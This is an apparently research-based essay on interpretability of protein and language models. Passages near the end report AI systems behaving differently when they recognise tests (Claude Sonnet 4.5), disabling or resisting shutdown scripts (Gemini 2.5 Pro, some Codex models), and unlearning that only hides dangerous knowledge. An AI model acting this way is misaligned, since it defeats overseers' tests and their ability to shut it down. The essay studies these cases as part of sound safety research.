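A third possibility is closer to CAFA, but without the wait for results. Entrants would explain part of a public network, and the organisers would apply the test suggested earlier for a single part, using new prompts and ablations. Entrants would have to submit their explanations before seeing the prompts, because otherwise they could run the network on those prompts first. To separate rival explanations, the organisers should choose the ablations for which the entries' predictions differ most.

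Models trained on proteins offer a different kind of known answer. Biologists have spent decades recording where proteins have active sites, binding sites and domains, mostly for purposes unrelated to neural networks. If an interpreter claims that a feature in a model represents a binding site, others can check the claim against those records.

### Features in ESM-2

ESM-2 is a transformer trained to predict hidden residues in protein sequences, without any information about their structures or functions. Its smallest version has 8 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream with 320 dimensions.

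In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 items on each layer of this version. They compared the items with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators have reviewed. They measured agreement with the *F* score above, but counted a domain as found if the item was active anywhere in it. For example, one item was active only on two particular residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, so its precision was 1. Because these domains are hundreds of residues long, its recall counted residue by residue was only 0.011, which would have given an *F* score of about 0.02. Counting whole domains raised both the recall and the *F* score to 1.

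An item counted as matching an annotation if its *F* score was above 0.5 on both a set of 25,000 proteins and a second set.

| | Most matches in any layer | Kinds of annotation matched |
|---|---|---|
| The 320 numbers in the residual stream | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder items | 2,548 | 143 |

Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence of superposition. The difference is smaller as a proportion, 14% (46 of 320) against 25% (2,548 of 10,240). The increase from 15 to 143 kinds of annotation is more impressive, though a larger set also has more chances to match. The comparison also doesn't settle the earlier dispute over neurons, because the paper uses "neurons" to mean the numbers in the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition, rather than the neurons inside the MLP layers.

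To check their results against chance, the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched the more complex biological annotations, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. A feature for a binding site is therefore much better evidence that ESM-2 has learned something than a feature for glycine, which is weak evidence because the input already specifies which residues are glycine.

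Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the records. One item was active on a short pattern called a Nudix box, including in a protein where Swiss-Prot listed no such pattern but a separate database, InterPro, did. This is like a small blind test, because the item's activity predicted a label that the researchers hadn't used.

Fewer than 20% of the items matched any annotation. For a sample of 1,200 items, a language model wrote descriptions and used them to predict how active each item would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. Some unmatched items may represent biology that nobody has recorded, and others may be artifacts of the method, but the two can't be distinguished using the Swiss-Prot records.

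### When and where folding models compute a structure

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from the output of ESM-2. ESMFold has 48 blocks of calculation between ESM-2 and the final coordinates. Each block updates a vector for every residue and a vector for every pair of residues.

The researchers wanted to know where in these blocks the model determines whether a stretch of chain will be a helix or a hairpin (two straight strands side by side, joined by a tight turn). They used activation patching, replacing the vectors for a helical stretch of one protein with those for a hairpin in another, the donor, and also did the reverse.

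When they replaced both sets of vectors in every block, the stretch took on the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful cases, they then replaced one set of vectors in one block at a time. Replacing the residue vectors worked mainly in the first eight blocks and best in the first, where it succeeded about 40% of the time. Replacing the pair vectors began to work around block 25 and worked best near block 35. The donor's information therefore starts in the residue vectors and ends up in the pair vectors. When the researchers blocked the path from the residue vectors to the pair vectors during roughly the first ten blocks, the information no longer reached the pair vectors.

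They also tried to identify the information. In the early blocks, they found a direction in the residue vectors that separated positively charged residues from negatively charged ones. Real hairpins often have opposite charges facing each other across the two strands. Shifting the vectors of two neighbouring helices along this direction, towards opposite charges, made the model produce hairpins. Shifting those of both strands in an existing hairpin towards the same charge moved the strands about 10 Å apart, as repulsion would.

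In the late blocks, a probe could predict the distance between two residues from their pair vector, accounting for about 90% of the variation. Pushing the vectors towards a shorter distance also produced hairpins, but this took a push of 20 standard deviations, far outside the model's normal range. This shows that later calculations treat this direction as distance when the signal is very strong. The patching results are better evidence about normal operation, because the patched vectors came from real proteins.

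The same two stages appeared in OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and in Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. Lu and colleagues also used a linear transformation to map pair vectors from those models into ESMFold's representation space, then patched them into ESMFold. At the best block, this produced the donor's shape about 15% of the time with vectors from OpenFold and 10% with vectors from Boltz-1, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. All three models keep separate vectors for residues and pairs, as AlphaFold 2 does, so their agreement may partly reflect that shared design.

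This study comes closer than most to a check against known answers, because a standard program can classify the output as a helix or a hairpin, and chemistry predicts how charges should behave. But it covers only short stretches of 12 to 25 residues. The models' confidence in the altered structures was also low, and the researchers couldn't find sequences that would fold into them.

### Tracing circuits with ProtoMech

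Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to explain how the layers of the small ESM-2 model work together. Their tool, ProtoMech, replaces all of the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. They tested the replacement on two tasks. In one, a probe used the final MLP output to predict whether a protein belonged to a particular family. In the other, a small network used the same output to predict how well mutated proteins work, and they compared its ranking of those proteins with laboratory measurements.

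| What supplied the final MLP output | Families (*F* score) | Mutations (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 itself | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| The whole cross-layer transcoder | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| A circuit from it | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary transcoders, one per layer | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A circuit from those | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The whole cross-layer transcoder kept 89% and 82% of ESM-2's performance. The circuits kept 79% and 74% with an average of 150 and 167 items, less than 1% of those available. The search for a circuit normally stopped once the circuit had recovered 70% of ESM-2's performance, so the small number of items is more informative than the circuits' percentages, which partly reflect that rule.

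The circuits behind these figures don't explain what the attention layers do. The researchers kept those layers' outputs at their original values, because errors built up badly when they recalculated them. On protein families where ESM-2's *F* score was below 0.5, the circuits did better than ESM-2, averaging 0.43 against 0.39. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the circuits filter out noise. That may be useful for making predictions, but an explanation of ESM-2 should reproduce the model's mistakes, and these circuits avoid some of them.

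The circuits do contain recognisable biology. In the circuit for protein kinases, an item in layer 1 responds to arginine. It feeds an item in layer 3 that responds to the sequence histidine-arginine-aspartic acid, which kinases need for catalysis. Items in layer 5 respond to the ATP-binding site and to a loop that holds ATP in place. A circuit for proteins that bind NADP⁺ similarly goes from single residues to the Rossmann fold and then to particular binding sites.

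This order from simple to complex is plausible, but the researchers labelled the items by hand and chose examples partly because annotations were available for them. They also replaced a tryptophan that is essential to GB1, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, and two items in the circuit for GB1 switched off. Those items detect tryptophan, so they would have switched off whether or not ESM-2 had learned the residue's role in the protein. An item for water-repelling contacts also weakened, which is slightly better evidence that ESM-2 had learned that role.

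*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates new protein sequences.

### What a match with "active site" shows

Suppose a feature in ESM-2 is active on the active-site residues of enzymes and almost nowhere else. This is good evidence about what the feature represents, but "active site" names a function of the protein. The feature's own function is whatever it contributes to ESM-2's task of predicting hidden residues, and biologists' annotations contain no information about that. Later layers might use the feature to predict the residues in the site or others nearby, or they might not use it at all.

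The label could also be too specific. Active-site residues change little during evolution, and a few kinds, such as histidine and aspartic acid, are especially common among them. A feature for conserved histidines would therefore match many of the same annotations as a feature for active sites. An interpreter could test the feature on proteins that descend from enzymes but have lost a catalytic residue and no longer catalyse anything. If the feature is still active on the rest of the old site, it probably represents a family resemblance more than a working active site.

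Testing whether ESM-2 uses the feature requires changing it. If ESM-2 uses it to predict active-site residues, removing it should worsen those predictions more than predictions at equally conserved positions elsewhere. Simon and Zou ran a similar experiment on a simpler pattern, the glycine at every third position in collagen. At a single glycine, they strengthened three features that respond to this pattern, and ESM-2 then gave a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three residues away. Strengthening features that respond to any glycine had no such effect. So the model can use the collagen features to continue the pattern, at least in the short artificial sequence they tested.

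*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how far a model's method can be from the obvious one. Cells start building nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first residue of a sequence, the small ESM-2 model nearly always predicted methionine. It predicted methionine even for shuffled and random sequences, and for most of 500 proteins whose recorded sequence begins with something else. Methionine is a sensible guess for a hidden first residue, but the model's prediction depended little on the rest of the protein.

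ESM-2's prediction of methionine was traced to an attention head in the last layer, which reads from a marker placed before every sequence. An earlier head helps direct it to that marker. In a model that no longer predicted methionine, restoring only the earlier head brought the prediction back in 50% of sequences, restoring only the last-layer head did so in 5%, and restoring both did so in all of them. The effect of restoring each head therefore depends on the other, much as the effects of mutating two coupled residues do in a double-mutant cycle.

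When Jedryszek and Crook ran the circuit without the rest of the model, it predicted methionine at 41% of the positions they tested inside a protein. The complete model never predicted methionine at those positions, because other circuits that respond to the surrounding residues outweigh this one there. The label "start of a protein" would match the complete model's predictions well, but it would wrongly imply that this circuit stays off inside a protein.

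## Going from the function of a part to the behaviour of the whole

An interpreter can describe a circuit correctly and still be wrong about what the whole model does, as the methionine circuit in ESM-2 shows. Biologists have the same difficulty with proteins, because they can know which reaction an enzyme catalyses without knowing what the enzyme does for the animal.

### Proteins with more than one job

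The lens of a duck's eye is packed with proteins called crystallins, which keep it transparent and help it bend light. One of them, delta-2 crystallin, is the same protein as argininosuccinate lyase, an enzyme that produces the amino acid arginine. Two other duck crystallins are lactate dehydrogenase and alpha-enolase, which help cells get energy from sugar. According to *Moonlighting Proteins*, these enzymes can serve as crystallins because they are stable and stay dissolved at very high concentrations. They probably contribute little to metabolism in the lens, so their role depends on the type of cell that makes them.

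A crystallographer who solved the structure of delta-2 crystallin would find a working active site and might infer the reaction from it, as Hermann and colleagues did for Tm0936. But the active site doesn't show that the protein also fills the lens of the eye. Nor do its stability and solubility, since many proteins outside the lens have both. To discover this second role, a biologist has to know where the animal makes the protein and how much it makes.

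Jeffery (2015), in *Why study moonlighting proteins?*, counts more than 270 known moonlighting proteins, which each have two or more distinct functions. Some disease-causing bacteria use the enzyme enolase inside the cell to break down sugar, but also carry it on their surface, where it binds human proteins and helps the bacteria invade tissue. Enzymes that moonlight this way have no known signal for attaching to the surface, so researchers can't tell from their sequences that they go there.

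Second jobs also make it riskier to copy labels between similar proteins. Delta-1 crystallin shares 89% of its residues with the enzyme delta-2 crystallin, which would normally make copying the label look very safe, but delta-1 has no catalytic activity. Mammals have two versions of the enzyme aconitase that catalyse the same reaction but have different second jobs. The cytoplasmic version binds messenger RNA, and the mitochondrial version helps maintain mitochondrial DNA.

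A protein sometimes changes shape when it changes role. RfaH, a bacterial protein, first helps the cell copy certain genes into RNA. One of its domains then refolds from helices into strands, and the protein helps start translating that RNA into protein. Knowing both shapes would give a biologist a good clue that RfaH has two roles. Even a complete conformational ensemble of delta-2 crystallin might not reveal its role in the lens, because the protein doesn't need a new shape for that role.

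### Evidence from a protein's surroundings

Biologists therefore add evidence from outside the protein, such as the neighbouring genes in bacteria. Bacterial genes for one pathway often sit side by side, and the cell copies them into a single strand of RNA. Evolution reshuffles the order of genes, so if an unknown gene sits next to the same arginine-making genes in many distantly related species, its protein probably helps make arginine too. This evidence suggests the pathway but not the reaction the protein catalyses, which biologists may be able to infer from its structure. The method works much less well in animals, where neighbouring genes often have unrelated functions.

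Another clue is what the protein binds to. Researchers attach a chemical tag to it, break the cells open, pull the tagged protein out and identify whatever comes with it. A protein that always comes out with ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, probably works there. But breaking a cell open mixes molecules that never meet in the living cell, so researchers also need to check that the protein and whatever came out with it occur in the same part of the cell.

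The most direct test is a knockout, in which researchers delete a gene and see what goes wrong. The result depends heavily on the conditions, so a gene that seems unimportant under one set of conditions may matter under another. In a rich laboratory medium, yeast can survive the loss of any one of about four-fifths of its genes. But in 2008 Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew yeast deletion strains under hundreds of conditions and found that 97% of the genes mattered for growth in at least one of them.

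A knockout also removes all of a protein's functions at once. To separate them, biologists look for a mutant that has lost one function but kept another. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* gives the example of Ure2, a yeast protein that helps control which sources of nitrogen the cell uses and works as an enzyme. Some mutants no longer control nitrogen use but are still active as enzymes, so the enzyme activity doesn't depend on the other function.

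### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of the token "John" in two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Neurons in this model are slightly more complicated than the simple one described at the start. Each multiplies two readings of the incoming vector *x*:

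*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e^−*z*)

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. SiLU(*z*) is close to *z* when *z* is large and close to 0 when *z* is very negative, so the first factor works as a gate. Suppose *u*·*x* is −2. If *g*·*x* is 4, the gate is open and *a* is about −7.9. If *g*·*x* is −4, the gate is nearly shut and *a* is only about 0.14. In the "John" neuron, the activation is always negative when the gate is open, so in practice the neuron adds a positive multiple of −*w*, which raises "John".

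An interpreter can read this much from the neuron itself, because *w* never changes. The reading is fairly safe because the neuron is in layer 28 of 32, so few later layers can transform its output. For a neuron near the start, the same reading would be much weaker evidence about the model's final output. The usual approach, looking at the texts that activate a neuron, did worse here. An automated description of this neuron's triggers doesn't mention John.

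The rest of the neuron's role depends on the surrounding circuit. Its output vector doesn't show why a question about passwords and a question about the Bible both open the gate, whether "John" will score higher than the other candidates, or which John the model is naming. The neuron adds the same vector for both questions, so other parts must determine whether the model goes on to write "the Ripper".

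Biologists would probably consider the "John" neuron closer to a pleiotropic protein than to a moonlighting one. Pleiotropic proteins have a single biochemical function that matters in several processes, and *MoonProt*, a database of moonlighting proteins, excludes them. The neuron similarly makes one contribution that the model uses for two facts. In the Gene Ontology's terms, it has one molecular function and takes part in two processes. To moonlight like delta-2 crystallin, a neuron would have to do two different things with the same output, for instance if one later part used it to detect a name and another used it to detect religious text.

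Like biologists, interpreters can gather evidence from a part's surroundings. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of a network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the occasions on which the neuron fired by the circuit involved. One neuron was used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes. This is like finding a protein's binding partners, except that the interpreter observes the interactions in the intact network.

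### Facts spread over many neurons

The "John" neuron doesn't store either fact by itself. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an interpreter can still understand how the model recalls it.

Changing one neuron may do so little because many others raise the score of the same word. Suppose ten neurons each raise the score of "John" by 0.5 relative to its only serious rival, and that without them the two words would be equally likely. Together they raise it by 5, which makes the odds e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, and the probability of "John" 99.3%. Without one of them, the odds are e^4.5 to 1, or about 90 to 1, and the probability is 98.9%. An interpreter who removed each neuron separately would see almost no effect from any of them, although removing all ten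 would bring the probability down to 50%. The neurons' effects simply add, so any nine are enough to make "John" very likely even though none is a backup for another.

The label on one neuron is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned a particular fact, and so is the result of removing that neuron. A set of related neurons that together raise the right answer's score is much better evidence. The interpreter still has to check how their effects combine, because ten relevant neurons might include some that lower the score.

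### Do descriptions of the parts add up?

Some researchers once hoped that a long enough list of well-described parts would explain the model. The 2024 post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* spells out the assumption behind this hope, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation.

Small errors in the catalogue could spoil this. Suppose an interpreter has described 10,000 neurons, and each description is off by 0.01 in its effect on some token's score. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 (√10,000 × 0.01). If they all have the same sign, the total is 100, which would make the prediction worthless. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by simulating neurons, but they measured each neuron's recovery separately, so their result doesn't show which case is more realistic. A better test would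 be to replace thousands of neurons with their descriptions at the same time.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team said that progress towards that goal, its own and other people's, had been disappointing. It gave several reasons:

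- Models increasingly work as agents that use tools and take many steps, partly at random, so explaining one prediction covers very little of what they do.
- Superposition, especially across layers, makes the parts hard to separate.
- Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors. Bigger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error isn't just noise.
- Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results hard to interpret.

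The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks most of the field's successes come from the clear structure. It sees full reverse engineering as one bet among several, but doesn't think it is useless or should stop.

The DeepMind team's main example of a success with partial understanding involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's rate of bad conduct had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers there subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team considers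 it unlikely but possible that the direction also carried some misaligned concepts and so caused the bad conduct itself.

In another case the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its task. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given a similar instruction.

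The reason about agents seems the strongest. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. An agent that processes 100,000 tokens would use neurons about 29 billion times, and researchers couldn't tell which of those uses mattered from even a perfect label for each neuron. Two of the other reasons look weaker than they did in 2025. Ahmad and colleagues found that some compensation follows a straight line, so researchers may be able to allow for it. Researchers who study neurons directly also avoid a dictionary's errors.

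One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that choosing work by its expected usefulness steers people away from theories like Newton's and Darwin's, whose uses nobody could have predicted. Another replies that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on some task, they will drop work that produced understanding but did not perform better. The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding, as when researchers try to find a goal that others have hidden in a model. However, such audits test claims about the model's behaviour rather than its mechanism.

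### The comparison with brains

Bence Ölveczky, a neuroscientist at Harvard, raises a similar doubt about brains in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). He began by studying how the retina detects motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases, researchers could trace signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complicated ability down into simple steps. The cortex has been much harder to analyse this way. Ölveczky argues that many complex behaviours have resisted this approach, and that explaining them may require a different idea of what it means to understand something.

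This is one scientist's view, and part of the trouble may be a lack of data, since nobody can record every cell in a cortex. But that is probably not the whole problem, because interpreters can record everything in a neural network and the DeepMind team was still disappointed. The retina and the song system may also have been unusually easy to understand, because each does a narrow job through a known series of stages. The best-understood circuits in neural networks, such as those for curves and modular addition, are narrow in the same way.

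### The case for optimism in 2026

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the evidence on neurons. If most neurons in a model have one main function, researchers don't have to untangle the network before they study it. They can observe its neurons and circuits directly, and have AI agents run experiments on a scale people never could. Cammarata says most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and describes the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood.

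That is an encouraging result, but InceptionV1 only labels pictures, so questions about its goals or its behaviour over a long task don't arise. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its evidence is mostly about parts, so it doesn't contradict the DeepMind team's main complaint, which is about behaviour. A model could still behave unexpectedly even if every neuron had a clear label, just as a complete list of an animal's proteins wouldn't tell a biologist how the animal behaves.

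testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability was partly meant to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in situations they hadn't yet seen. Descriptions based on ordinary text may not hold there. The search for unusual inputs by Tigges and colleagues helps only partly, because it covered neurons one at a time, while an unexpected behaviour may come from an unusual combination of neurons that each fire normally.

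To find out who is right, researchers could use descriptions of the parts to predict what a model will do in a new kind of situation before they run it. They should then compare those predictions with ones from people who have seen only the model's past behaviour. If the descriptions don't make the predictions more accurate, they don't yet explain the behaviour of the whole, even if each one is accurate.

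A model's aims are even harder to infer from its parts, because an aim is a pattern in what the model does across many situations. A neuron that responds to text about deception might help the model to deceive, to notice when others do, or to write a crime novel. Some broad behaviours do depend on something simple. The DeepMind team had earlier found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, and that removing it made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. But that direction doesn't explain how the model judges which requests are harmful, let alone whether it has a hidden goal.

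### What structure can tell someone who needs assurance

A hospital or a government may have to decide whether to trust a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people who can't see a model's internal mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and will struggle to rule it out. Examining the model's structure can help, but it is much better for showing that something is present than that it is absent.

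For example, developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, then test it and find that it no longer answers correctly. Shone and Dunlap looked inside models that had been trained this way to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. The models' wrong answers couldn't have revealed this. It matters to anyone deciding whether to release the weights, because somebody else might restore the knowledge.

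Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous would require an account of nearly all its parts. By Cammarata's rough count, 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so that leaves between 66,000 and 131,000 poles unexplained. They may all be harmless, but nobody can promise that, and a dangerous behaviour could also arise from neurons whose labels seem harmless. In a 2025 interview, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said he didn't expect interpretability to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised a more modest hope that interpretability could pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods used to cover what it misses.

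One can estimate how often a model misbehaves by testing it, without knowing anything about its neurons. If it behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen tests, one can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.1% of the time. This holds only if real use resembles the tests and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Even then, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day in a system that handles ten million conversations daily.

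The two kinds of evidence are therefore more useful together, as they were for Sonnet 4.5. The behavioural tests gave a figure of 0%, and changing the model's activations showed that the figure couldn't be trusted. Similarly, drug regulators want to know which protein a drug binds, because this suggests which side effects to look for, but they don't approve the drug until it has been tested in people. Someone responsible for a model could use knowledge of its parts to choose harder tests, but should be suspicious of any assurance based on the parts alone.
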